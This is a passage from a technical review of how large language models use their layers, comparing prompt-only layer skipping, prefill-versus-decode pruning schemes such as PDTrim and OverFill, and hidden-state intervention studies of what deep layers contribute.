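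Qwen3-8B needs exact keys and exact values together. Exact keys alone more than tripled its added loss, and exact values alone lowered retrieval from 93.7% to 82.4%. The errors in its approximate keys and values evidently partly offset each other. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that applies its layers four times. With keys from the first pass and values from the fourth, the model predicted the end of the text at every position.

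### A deeper split, POP and SwiftKV

Most of Llama's retrieval failure disappears if the prompt passes through a few more layers. The retrieval scores below are for prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the losses are for new tokens.

| Layers for earlier prompt tokens | Retrieval, copied | Retrieval, fitted | Added loss, copied | Added loss, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 32 | 11.6 | 60.7 | 0.505 | 1.006 |
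| 16 of 32 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 0.563 | 0.085 |
| 20 of 32 | 95.0 | 98.7 | 0.406 | 0.030 |

The collapse at the shallow split is therefore mainly evidence that retrieval needs layers 13 to 20, in the middle of the stack. It is only weak evidence about the last third, which POP skips. On Llama, POP scores 94.1%, 4.6 points below RidgeFill's fitted estimate with 20 layers, even though POP runs the prompt through 22. Most of that advantage comes from estimating the missing state instead of copying it, since copying with 20 layers reaches only 95.0%. However, RidgeFill also processes the last 4,096 tokens in full, so at this depth it needs more arithmetic than POP for prompts shorter than about 46,000 tokens.

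On Qwen3-8B, POP retrieves 98.7% of needles, the same as the intact model. But across eight RULER tasks, which also include counting words and tracing variables, POP scores 86.3 and the intact model scores 91.8. POP's losses on this model evidently come from tasks other than finding a single fact.

Johnston and Smith also compared their estimate with SwiftKV's trained key and value matrices on Llama-3.1-8B, with the split after 16 layers. On distance-dependent tokens, the fitted estimate added 0.339 nats of loss, while the released SwiftKV model added 0.568. SwiftKV's trained matrices added 0.115 when they were also used with 4,096 fully processed tokens at the end.

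So the state after layer 16 contains much of the detail that the regression fails to extract. The regression probably misses it because it minimises squared error in the hidden state, whereas SwiftKV's training minimises the effect on the model's predictions. The difference between a 5 and a 9 may be a tiny part of the hidden state but still determine which digit the model writes. The two methods were compared only on loss, so it is unclear whether SwiftKV's training also restores exact copying.

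### The question decides which tokens matter

The approximation errors are spread fairly evenly across different kinds of token. When tokens in Llama and Qwen3.5-9B were grouped into words, numbers, punctuation and other kinds, the group with the largest average error had only 8% to 13% more than the group with the smallest. But by a gradient-based estimate, 5% of the tokens caused 80% of the damage from these errors in Llama and 63% in Qwen3.5-9B.

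Attention explains much of this, because errors in keys, like errors in values, do little harm on a token that receives little attention. If an error changes one token's attention score by ε, the output of the attention step changes by at most:

2 V a (e^|ε| − 1)

Here a is the token's attention weight, and V is the length of the longest value vector among the tokens attended to.

Johnston and Smith used this to decide which tokens to process in full. They chose the 10% of prompt tokens that received the most attention from the last 64 tokens, which normally contain the question. They measured this attention in the lower layers, before any approximation. As controls, they chose the same number of tokens at random, or by the attention they received from 64 tokens before the question. The scores are retrieval percentages when fitted estimates were used for the remaining tokens.

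| Earlier tokens processed in full | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 83.6 | 93.7 |
| 10%, at random | 70.0 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| 10%, chosen without the question | 83.6 | 85.8 | not tested |
| 10%, chosen with the question | 99.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 |
| All | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.7 |

Using the question to choose which tokens to process in full restored retrieval completely in two of the three models. Llama retrieved 98.3% even when all the other tokens used the crude copied state, compared with 11.6% before. The crude state was therefore good enough for most of the prompt. For a few tokens, the upper layers store detail that the state at the split does not supply in a form they can use, and the question determines which tokens those are. Whether a layer is redundant for the prompt therefore depends on the token and the question as well as the layer.

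Qwen3-8B is an exception. Choosing tokens with the question made it slightly worse, and all the declines were on tasks with several needles. Johnston and Smith have no tested explanation, but the splices suggest that this model performs badly when exact and approximate entries are mixed. The two models that recovered perfect retrieval were still worse than the intact models at predicting distance-dependent tokens, with losses 0.41 and 0.43 nats higher.

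The dependence on the question can be a problem when a server stores a document's KV cache and reuses it for later questions. In one test, Llama and Qwen3.5-9B answered a second question from a cache prepared for the first, and got at least as many right as the intact models. But the second question was about another number in a sentence of the same form, and the chosen tokens typically already included about 85% of that sentence. A question on a different subject would be a harder test.

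### Answers that draw on the whole prompt

Processing a few chosen tokens in full should help less when the answer depends on thousands of them. For Qwen3.8-27B, Johnston and Smith placed the split after 16 of 64 layers and processed about 30% of the earlier tokens in full. The model still scored at least 96% on every needle task. In common-word extraction, which asks for the most frequent words in a long list, its score fell from 64.0% to 54.0% at 16,000 tokens and from 82.0% to 68.5% at 32,000. Scores may have fallen most on this task because every occurrence of a word counts. But each score comes from only 20 items, and the 95% intervals for both drops include zero. The altered model also reached the answer-length limit more often.

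Summaries also draw on a whole document, though they rarely need its exact wording. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) tested how summaries depend on what individual layers store. They deleted the least-attended tokens from only one layer's KV cache at a time and had three models summarise papers, government reports and court judgments. For most layers, this had little effect on the quality of the summaries, but for certain layers it caused sharp drops.

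Pruning these sensitive layers also made the summaries much shorter. Llama-3.1-8B normally described a court's decision and its reasons, but with the cache of its most sensitive layer pruned, it wrote one sentence stating the question before the court. Gemma-7B reduced a physics paper to a fragment and a list of keywords. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer call such layers content amplification layers. Across layers, the correlation between the summaries' length and their word overlap with a reference summary ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a very short text can share few words with a long one, but the examples show that the summaries also left out the main findings.

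The layers needed for long summaries were at different depths in different models and for different kinds of document. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer removed 60% of Gemma's total cache, either by pruning all layers equally or by sparing the middle layers. Compared with equal pruning, sparing the middle layers raised the overlap score on scientific papers from 26.8 to 28.5 but lowered it on government reports from 26.8 to 23.2.

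This experiment removes stored tokens but leaves each layer's computation in place, so it tests whether the model needs a layer's record of the prompt, not whether an approximate record would be enough. With 60% of the cache removed equally from all layers, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 72% to 47%. When less was removed from the layers that a separate measure marked as sensitive, accuracy was 67%. The method chooses tokens without using the question, and Dehghanighobadi and Fischer acknowledge that it may still discard tokens that matter only for a particular question.

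## Results that point the other way: when the prompt stage is the fragile one

*PDTrim*, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, concludes that pruning does more harm when a model reads its prompt than when it writes its reply. Other groups have a large model read the prompt and a smaller one write the reply, and report large gains over using the small model for both. Both results seem at first to conflict with the finding that prompt tokens can skip a third of the layers.

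### The argument from a contaminated cache

*PDTrim* argues that pruning errors in prefill damage the whole prompt's cache, which every decode step rereads, while an error in one decode step affects less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prefill is the more sensitive stage because its errors accumulate and grow.

They support this with a bound on the error in one attention step. Suppose pruning changes the current token's query q by Δq, the stored keys K by ΔK and the stored values V by ΔV. If the product of two small changes is ignored, the error E in the attention output satisfies:

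‖E‖ ≤ (c/√d) × (‖Δq‖ ‖K‖ + ‖q‖ ‖ΔK‖) × ‖V‖ + ‖ΔV‖

The bars denote size, which for a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number of entries in a key is d, and c limits how fast the softmax can change. The first term covers errors in the attention weights, and the last covers errors in the values those weights combine.

This is an upper limit, and it becomes very loose for long prompts because it grows with prompt length even when the actual error shrinks. Suppose each of 1,000 prompt tokens has an error of length 0.1 in its value vector. Then ‖ΔV‖ is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. But attention takes a weighted average of the value vectors, so these errors can shift its output by at most 0.1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and the weights are equal, the shift is about 0.003.

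The formula also doesn't include layer depth, so it cannot show at which depth skipping a layer during prompt processing does harm. Since skipping a layer at this stage changes only the keys and values in the layers above it, the argument is strongest for early layers and weakest for deep ones.

The comparison between the stages is also uneven, because it compares a whole prompt with a single decode step. Pruning a layer during the reply removes it at every step, and each generated token leaves flawed key-value cache entries for the tokens after it. In a long reply to a short prompt, these entries soon outnumber the prompt's.

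*Mix-Quant* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same mechanics. It studies rounding numbers to four bits, which disturbs a model without removing any layers. Rounding during prefill does not change the prompt's tokens, and errors on tokens that receive little attention have little effect. Rounding during decode can change which token the model writes, and all later tokens then build on that changed text. *Mix-Quant* therefore rounds aggressively during prefill and keeps high precision for decode.

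The 2025 preprint of *PDTrim* itself contains a result that fits this view. In selected layers, the decode stage used only the entries from the beginning and end of the prompt. With half the tokens dropped, Llama-3.1-8B's average on five tests fell only from 53.23 to 52.91. The method chose layers whose attention was already concentrated on the beginning and end, so the dropped entries would have had small weights.

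But reading the prompt at higher precision can also improve replies written at low precision. *Progressive Mixed-Precision Decoding for Efficient LLM Inference* (2024) compared two versions of Vicuna-7B that both wrote their replies with two-bit weights. The version that read the prompt with three-bit weights did better on numerical tasks such as computing Fibonacci numbers. The paper attributes this to the prompt's role in steering the output. The comparison doesn't test whether writing at higher precision would have helped more.

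### How PDTrim chooses layers for each stage

*PDTrim* first marks a single set of layers for removal, choosing those whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity, as ShortGPT does. It can also merge two neighbouring layers by fine-tuning one of them to do the work of both. The fine-tuning leaves that layer's query, key and value matrices unchanged, so its cache entries stay compatible between the two stages.

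A random search then improves the set. At each step, the program swaps one deletion or merger for another and measures accuracy on 256 questions from MMLU and PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical tasks. It keeps every swap that raises accuracy, and keeps one that lowers accuracy by Δf with probability e^(−Δf/T), where T falls from 15 to 0.05 during the search. If accuracy is in percentage points, a swap that loses three points has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and almost no chance at the end. Accepting some losses keeps the search from settling too early on a mediocre set.

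The method treats the stages differently only at this point. For each removed layer, it tests whether restoring the layer in prefill alone improves accuracy. If the gain exceeds 3%, the method keeps the layer in prefill; otherwise, it removes the layer from both stages. With 256 questions and an accuracy near 60%, one standard error is about three points, so some of these decisions may reflect chance. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the noise.

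The layers removed from prefill are therefore always a subset of those removed from decode. Zhang and colleagues impose this rule because a layer that remains in decode needs the prompt's keys and values, and a prefill server without that layer would not supply them. POP solves this problem by filling the cache from the split layer's hidden state. *PDTrim* doesn't do this, so it never tests removing a layer for the prompt while keeping it for the reply.

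### What the gain from separate schemes shows

The main comparison uses LLaMA2-13B with ten of its 40 layers removed, or 24.4% of its weights. The tests include science questions (ARC), Chinese exam questions (CMMLU), multiple-choice math (MathQA) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and WNLI). Scores are in percent.

| Test | Intact | Same layers removed in both stages | Some layers kept in prefill |
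|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 79.42 | 64.02 | 69.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.38 | 37.88 | 40.02 |
| HellaSwag | 60.07 | 48.83 | 53.11 |
| MathQA | 32.09 | 26.06 | 28.44 |
| CMMLU | 34.73 | 33.99 | 35.37 |
| MMLU | 52.10 | 51.05 | 51.52 |
| RTE | 69.31 | 63.54 | 64.26 |
| WNLI | 66.20 | 53.12 | 53.52 |
| Average | 55.29 | 47.31 | 49.50 |

Pruning separately for prefill and decode scores higher on every test than uniform pruning, and recovers 2.19 of the 7.98 points that uniform pruning loses. Zhang and colleagues also tried this with two older pruning methods, ShortGPT and LLM-Pruner, which removes parts of layers. They used each method to choose what to remove for decode, then kept some of it for prefill. Average scores rose by 1.9 to 4.5 points across four models.

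These gains are consistent, but the separate scheme also prunes less. It removes the same layers as before from decode but restores some of them to prefill. A model that loses fewer layers should usually do better, and the method restores only layers whose return clearly raised accuracy on the calibration questions. Restoring layers to decode instead, under the same 3% rule, would probably produce a gain too. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table which stage is more fragile.

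*PDTrim* does show that deep layers can be useful for reading the prompt when they are missing during the writing of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removes layers 24, 25 and 26, merges 22 with 23, and merges 27 with 28. It made the same choice with either of two calibration datasets and with 256, 512 or 1,024 samples. At least three layers above these remain. If prefill runs a layer that decode lacks, those top layers receive more accurate keys and values for the prompt, so decode can use the results of a computation it no longer performs. The paper does not list which layers prefill kept.

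The tests are also hard to interpret because the model only chooses among given answers and writes almost nothing. *PDTrim* does not explain which tokens of such a question count as decode. If the last prompt token counted as part of prefill, as it normally does on such servers, keeping a layer in prefill also kept it for predicting the first token of the answer. Tests of POP by He and colleagues showed that much can depend on that one token. Some of the apparent sensitivity in reading the prompt could therefore be sensitivity in predicting the answer.

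*PDTrim* includes two tests with written answers. Removing 15.3% of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score from 76.36% to 73.48% on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow precise instructions, and from 68.95% to 66.99% on HumanEval. The other pruning methods tested scored much lower on both. But these tests include no version with the same layers removed in both stages, so they don't show how much pruning the two stages differently contributed.

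### A large reader and a small writer

*OverFill* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for the prompt's importance. It uses a full model to read the system instructions and the user's message, and a pruned copy to write the reply. The aim is speed, since the pruned copy saves time at every decode step and the full model runs only once.

They prune the model's width and keep all its layers. For Llama-3.2-3B, they shorten the hidden state from 3,072 numbers to 1,689 and shrink the feed-forward steps in proportion, which leaves 1.24 billion of the model's 3.21 billion parameters. They run a small sample of text through the model and keep the hidden-state entries with the largest average activations. The number of layers and the size of the keys and values stay the same, so the narrow model can use the full model's cache directly.

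Next they freeze the full model and train the pruned one to predict the replies in seven million instruction examples, using the full model's cache of each prompt. As a control, they train an identical pruned model that reads the prompts itself. The table compares both with the original 3B model. The last column shows what share of the gap between the control and the original is closed when the full model reads the prompt. Translation is scored by overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are percentages.

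| Test | Pruned model reads and writes | Full model reads, pruned writes | Full model reads and writes | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.7 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 101% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.4 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 99% |
| Translation from German | 14.7 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 75% |
| MMLU-Redux | 26.1 | 40.9 | 57.0 | 48% |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 59.2 | 78.4 | 42% |
| IFEval | 26.4 | 44.2 | 69.5 | 41% |
| MATH | 6.1 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 8% |
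| CRUXEval (reasoning about code) | 8.6 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 1% |

Averaged over seven tests, the score improves by 83.2% relative to the control. Larger versions, with an 8B reader and 3B writer or a 14B reader and 7B writer, also beat their controls on every test. The 3B–1B pair beats Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with much more training, on six of nine tests.

The largest gains probably have little to do with the cache. In MMLU and ARC, the answer is a single letter, and the full model predicts the first token of the reply from the last prompt token, so the small writer may only have to end the reply. This would explain why the 8B–3B and 14B–7B pairs score exactly the same as their full models on both tests, and why cutting the writer to 0.5 billion parameters did not lower the ARC score. MMLU-Redux has similar questions but requires the model to write out its reasoning first, and there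 the large reader closes about half the gap instead of all of it.

GSM8K is better evidence, because the small, pruned model writes nearly the whole solution. Using the full model's cache raises the small model's score by 13.8 points. Much of the remaining gap may come from the training data rather than the small model's size. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the original 3B model on instruction data, its GSM8K score fell from 78.4% to 64.4%, only 5.2 points above the small model's score with the full model's cache. By that comparison, a wide model matters more for reading the problem than for writing the solution.

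Kim and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gives to the correct token at every position up to the 1,024th. The version that used the large model to process the prompt kept its advantage throughout, but the advantage shrank with distance from the prompt, as the reply depended more on text that the small model had processed.

OverFill therefore gives good evidence that a model needs a detailed record of its prompt, but it doesn't show that this record requires the deep layers. A narrow reader has less capacity in every layer, while POP runs the lower two thirds of the stack at full width. OverFill's writer was also trained to use the full model's cache, whereas an ordinary model with layers removed for the reply has had no such training. Like *PDTrim*, OverFill doesn't test the opposite arrangement, a pruned reader with a full writer.

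Later systems have used a smaller model for one stage or the other. *BridgeKV* (2026) has a larger model read the prompt and a smaller one from the same family write the reply. Because the two models have different numbers of layers, a trained module translates the cache. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) does the reverse, with a pruned model reading the prompt and a full-size model writing the reply. Its developers trained the two models together, so the full-size model can use the pruned model's cache without translation. With enough training, either stage can apparently run on a smaller model, so the success of these systems is weak evidence about which stage is more fragile in an ordinary model.

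### Hidden states change less during decode

A different kind of measurement also suggests that more of the computation is redundant during decode than during prefill. In *AdaSkip*, He, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the input and output of every attention and feed-forward step, separately for prefill and decode. The two stages showed similar patterns across depth, but in all three models tested, each feed-forward step changed the hidden state's direction less during decode. The researchers therefore skipped additional feed-forward steps in that stage.

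Cosine similarity predicts some of the damage from skipping layers. He, Yao and colleagues skipped the layers with the highest similarity, and another model graded the output at 8.9 with one layer skipped, 6.1 with three and 4.2 with five. When they skipped only the layer with the lowest similarity, the grade fell below 1.

But the measure cannot show which stage needs a layer, because it does not account for what happens to the hidden state afterwards. In the last layer, even a large rotation of a prompt token's hidden state has no effect on the reply, while a small rotation during decoding can change the next word.

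### Which stage, and at which depth

Knowing whether reading or writing is more fragile overall doesn't tell us which layers each one depends on. Suppose that removing the first, middle or last third of a model's layers lowers its score by 80, 20 or 2 points when done for the prompt, and by 50, 15 or 30 points when done for the reply. The drops add up to 102 points for the prompt and 95 for the reply, so by this rough measure the prompt stage is more fragile. But removing the last third lowers the score fifteen times as much when done for the reply as when done for the prompt.

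By every account, the early layers are vital for reading the prompt. In POP's experiments, skipping the first third of the layers for the prompt left the model unable to do the tasks. Even in GLM-5.3-Flash, where the prompt is more sensitive than the continuation in the lower half of the layers, Ma and colleagues found that the continuation is more sensitive from layer 24 up. OverFill's gains and the contamination argument in *PDTrim* could both hold for reading as a whole, and POP could still be right about the deep layers.

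In the POP paper, He and colleagues also claim that decode is the more sensitive stage overall, because its importance scores are higher in most layers. This directly contradicts *PDTrim*. Neither paper properly measures which stage is more sensitive. POP's scores come from gradients and depend on the lengths of the prompts and replies, while *PDTrim* never prunes the prompt stage alone. There may be no general answer, because reading the prompt matters far more for a one-word answer about a long document than for an essay on a one-line topic.

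The results also disagree on whether processing the prompt at greater depth helps when the reply is generated at less depth. In *PDTrim* it does, at least for the layers that passed the 3% test. In the looped models of Huang and colleagues, replies generated with two passes were better when the prompt had been processed with one pass rather than five. These models reuse the same layers and share one cache between passes, so this effect may not occur in ordinary models. *PDTrim* would not have detected it anyway, because it removes a layer from both stages whenever keeping it for the prompt does not help.

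One experiment could resolve most of this by running the four-condition comparison, without retraining, on layers 22 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, the region that *PDTrim* prunes. It would fill the missing cache entries as in POP and use tests that require written answers, with both long documents and short problems as prompts.

POP skips layers 23 to 32 of this model for the prompt and loses less than two points on average, so removing layers 22 to 28 from the prompt alone would probably lower scores only slightly. For prefill to be the more fragile stage at this depth, removing the same layers from the reply alone would have to lower scores even less. The single-layer removals by Ma and colleagues make that unlikely, but they used fixed web text and different models.

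Repeating the experiment with a seven-layer block at every depth would give one damage curve for each stage. The curves would show where each stage is fragile and, when compared across the whole stack, which stage is more fragile overall for a given kind of task. The same design would work for width, with one narrow model trained to process the prompt for a full-size model that generates the reply, and another trained on the same data to generate the reply from a full-size model's cache of the prompt.

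## What the deep layers do: evidence from changing hidden states

Pruning shows whether a model can work without certain layers, but not what those layers contribute. To find out, researchers have changed individual hidden states and observed the effects on the rest of the network. The experiment closest to prompt-only pruning dates from 2024, two years before POP.

### Noise, frozen states and a swapped country

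Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran the current token through the model normally but altered the hidden state of every earlier token from a chosen layer upwards. In one version, they froze each earlier token's hidden state, so all higher layers computed keys and values from that same state, as in POP's cache filling. In another, they replaced the hidden state with noise of the same length and let the higher layers process the noise.

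They repeated this at successive depths in four 32-layer models. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B named the capitals of 194 countries, answered 1,000 questions about short passages (SQuAD) and summarised 100 news articles. Llemma-7B, a math model, added and subtracted single-digit numbers. The table shows the approximate layer from which each change no longer lowered the score.

| Task | Model | Frozen | Noise |
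|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | all three | 15 | 20 to 25 |
| Sums | Llemma-7B | 16 | 29 |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B | 20 | 25 to 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi-6B | 25 | never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 30 | never fully |
| News summaries | Llama2-7B | 20 | never fully |

Comparing the last two columns shows that when the model names capitals, the layers just above layer 15 still need a record of the earlier tokens, but the record available at layer 15 is good enough. Above about layer 25, the layers need no record at all. Mistral-7B needs almost its full depth for SQuAD, which requires copying a phrase from the passage. That fits the copying failures under prompt-only pruning, although Llama2-7B does the same task with far fewer layers.

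The earlier tokens include those the model has generated, so the experiment tests the storing of tokens in general, not just prompt tokens. The results suggest that a word of the reply also doesn't need deep processing once the model has used it to predict the next word. The answers for capitals and sums are very short, so nearly all the altered tokens in those tasks belonged to the prompt.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave a model the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the hidden states of "Italy" at one layer with those of "France" at the same layer, taken from another prompt. When they did this at a low layer, the model answered "Paris", because the higher layers used keys and values computed from the "France" states. When they did it in the top third of the layers, the model answered "Rome", because the information about Italy had already reached the token that predicts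 the answer.

The model may also have answered "Rome" because the tokens after "Italy", such as the question mark, had copied information about the country at lower layers, and the swap leaves their entries intact. The noise test rules this out for capitals, since it replaces every earlier token.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped the attention step in all layers above a chosen one. On the sums, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they chose, and they suggest that the model needs to attend to every number through to the top layer. But noise in the top 10% of layers did not reduce accuracy on the same sums, so a likelier explanation is that skipping attention also removes the information a token gets by attending to itself, which the noise leaves in place.

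### A layer's effect on the current token and on later ones

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the two jobs of a layer separately. They skipped one layer of Llama-3.1-70B at a time, on ten GSM8K problems, and recorded how this changed what each higher layer added to the hidden state. If u is a higher layer's normal update and ū is its update after the skip, the effect is:

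effect = ‖u − ū‖ / ‖u‖

If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 3), the difference has length 1 and the normal update has length 5, so the effect is 1/5, or 0.2. They kept the largest effect across tokens and problems instead of the average, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up.

First they skipped a layer for every token. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what higher layers computed, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Then they skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. In this test, layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later computation, apart from a few at the very top. The second half also affected predictions much less than the first half did.

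The architecture guarantees this only for the last layer. The drop in the middle is a property of the trained model, and it agrees with the write-read measurements in hybrids. However, a test on ten math problems could easily miss rare prompts that need the deep layers, such as one containing a long identifier.

Two other measurements change at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each layer's update and the hidden state it is added to. The cosine is negative in much of the first half of the model, which means that layers partly erase existing content, and positive in the second half, where they mostly strengthen it. At the same point, the logit lens's predictions begin to match the model's final prediction.

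Qwen3-32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to make little use of one another's results for earlier tokens. Little information moves between tokens until around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moves most of it. Skipping that layer for the prompt could do far more damage than skipping the layers next to it. Even in this model, though, the last layers matter little for later tokens.

### Does the boundary move with size or difficulty?

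A deeper model might use its extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. To find out, Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) points out that if the extra layers did something new, the early layers of both models should match by layer number instead. The maps cover only one pair of models, but they support skipping a fixed share of the layers rather than a fixed number.

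Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine between updates and hidden states usually turned from negative to positive between 56% and 75% of the way up the model, with no clear trend by model size. This boundary was at a similar depth in versions trained to reason at length, and it was also similar for competition math and everyday multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve by writing more tokens rather than by computing more deeply for each one.

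But the boundary's position depends on the measure. When Hu and colleagues instead looked for the layer where more than 30% of the logit lens's top five tokens match the final top five, they found it 86% to 97% of the way up. A third measure placed it at layer 1 for one model on GSM8K and at layer 20 or higher for the same model on other tasks. They acknowledge that their measures are unstable. None of these measures gives a reliable depth at which to stop processing a prompt.

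Training can also move the boundary. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. When the fine-tuning preserved general language ability, the models began combining information from different tokens at earlier layers. SPEED may have relied on a similar shift when it retrained a model to read prompts with 24 layers.

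### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The exceptions were the first layer, whose deletion ruined every model, and the last, which was critical in some. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of the middle layers seems to matter little.

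From these and other measurements they propose four stages:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. Layers up to about the middle build features of the text that may help with the next token or with later ones. The logit lens shows almost no progress towards a prediction.
3. Layers after the middle turn these features into a prediction. Neurons in the feed-forward steps that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and peak about 85% of the way up.
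4. The last layers adjust the result, mainly through neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens.

In the third stage, many neurons seem to contribute to each prediction, which would explain why removing one layer does so little harm. Lad and colleagues tested this by using the activity of such neurons to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Predictions from groups of neurons were more accurate than those from any single neuron.

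Under this scheme, the useful work on most prompt tokens ends after the second stage. But Lad and colleagues removed layers for all tokens at once, so their experiments cannot distinguish effects on storing from effects on predicting. They also warn that the stages overlap and that averages over a million tokens may hide differences between kinds of token.

### Early guesses and late answers

Some predictions are ready long before the last layer, but many early ones change. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens to track predictions across the layers of four models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top candidate was one of the ten most common tokens in the language more than 75% of the time, although such tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early candidates were no longer the top candidate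 at the last layer. The early candidates are mostly defaults, made before the model has processed much of the text.

The layer at which the right token first ranks highest depends on the type of token and its position in the answer. Words like "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 of 32 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12, because the earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict.

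This helps explain why POP does so badly on HotpotQA when the last prompt token skips the deep layers. That token predicts the first word of the answer, which takes more layers to predict than the words after it.

Gupta and colleagues then tested their interpretation of the layers by changing hidden states. They took the hidden state from which Pythia-6.9B was about to answer "positive" or "negative" in a sentiment task, and inserted it at the same layer when the model was about to answer an MMLU question with A, B, C or D. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, because higher layers could gather the options from the prompt again. At a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

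Together with the Italy experiment, this result shows that replacing a late hidden state changes the answer if the state belongs to the token making the prediction, but not if it belongs to the country named in the question. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but they show the difference between predicting and storing information more directly than any pruning result does.

### Text encoders made from truncated models

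A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector and doesn't generate any text. Search programs compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Developers often build encoders from language models, and several have removed the deep layers first, which tests whether a model can represent a text without them.

Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, removed the last layers, including the final layer, from four models. They then trained each model for 1,000 steps to give matching texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. The table shows average scores on 15 tasks, such as search and classification, with the change from the full model in brackets.

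| Model | Layers kept | Score | Layers kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25 of 32 | 63.5 (−1.5) | 5 of 32 | 58.1 (−6.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 22 of 32 | 63.1 (−0.1) | 8 of 32 | 59.0 (−4.2) |
| Qwen2-7B | 25 of 28 | 64.5 (+0.3) | 10 of 28 | 60.9 (−3.3) |
| Phi3-4B | 25 of 32 | 61.7 (−0.1) | 8 of 32 | 55.5 (−6.3) |

Scores decline gradually, without the sudden collapse Gromov and colleagues saw when pruned models answered questions. A Russian encoder, *GigaEmbeddings* (2025), scored 69.1 without the last 9 of its 36 layers and 69.3 with them.

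The training after the cut could have taught the remaining layers to do some of what the removed layers did, so Thennal D K and colleagues' results from before that training are stronger evidence. They took the average hidden state after each layer of the unmodified models and measured how well it summarized the text. Quality peaked around layers 22 to 25 and then declined towards the output. The last layers evidently reshape the hidden state to predict the next token, which makes it a somewhat worse summary of the text.

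An encoder only has to capture what a passage is about, so it can score well even after losing the exact digits of an identifier. These results therefore provide little evidence about prompts the model must copy from.

Encoders also differ from models that write text in which half of a layer they need more. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) removed attention or feed-forward steps from a search encoder built on Mistral-7B, without retraining it. Its score on 13 search tests fell from 59.1 to 24.7 without 16 feed-forward steps, and to 2.7 without 16 attention steps.

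In models that write or choose answers, by contrast, removing feed-forward steps does more damage than removing attention steps. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites results for Mistral in which removing eight attention steps lowers the average score over several tasks from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight feed-forward steps lowers it to 53.4%. (He, Sun and colleagues found a much smaller loss on MMLU.) The last layer is an extreme case. *ShortGPT* reports that removing its attention step in Llama2-7B raises perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing its feed-forward step raises it to 12.35. So the final layer takes almost no new information from earlier tokens when it helps predict the next one.

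After retraining, the encoder's score no longer depends much on which parts were removed. Mistral-7B scored 53.7 without 16 attention steps, 55.3 without 16 feed-forward steps, and 53.0 without the last 16 whole layers, compared with 56.1 for the full model.

### A different training objective

If next-token training causes this division of labour, a model trained another way should divide the work among its layers differently. Diffusion language models offer a test. They fill in hidden tokens in a text over several passes, and every token can attend to those on both sides.

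*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models: LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-token model; and Dream, which began as Qwen2.5 and then received diffusion training. In each model, the researchers skipped the layers with the highest cosine similarity between input and output, but never two in a row. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

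| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 74 | 62 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 51 |
| 4 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
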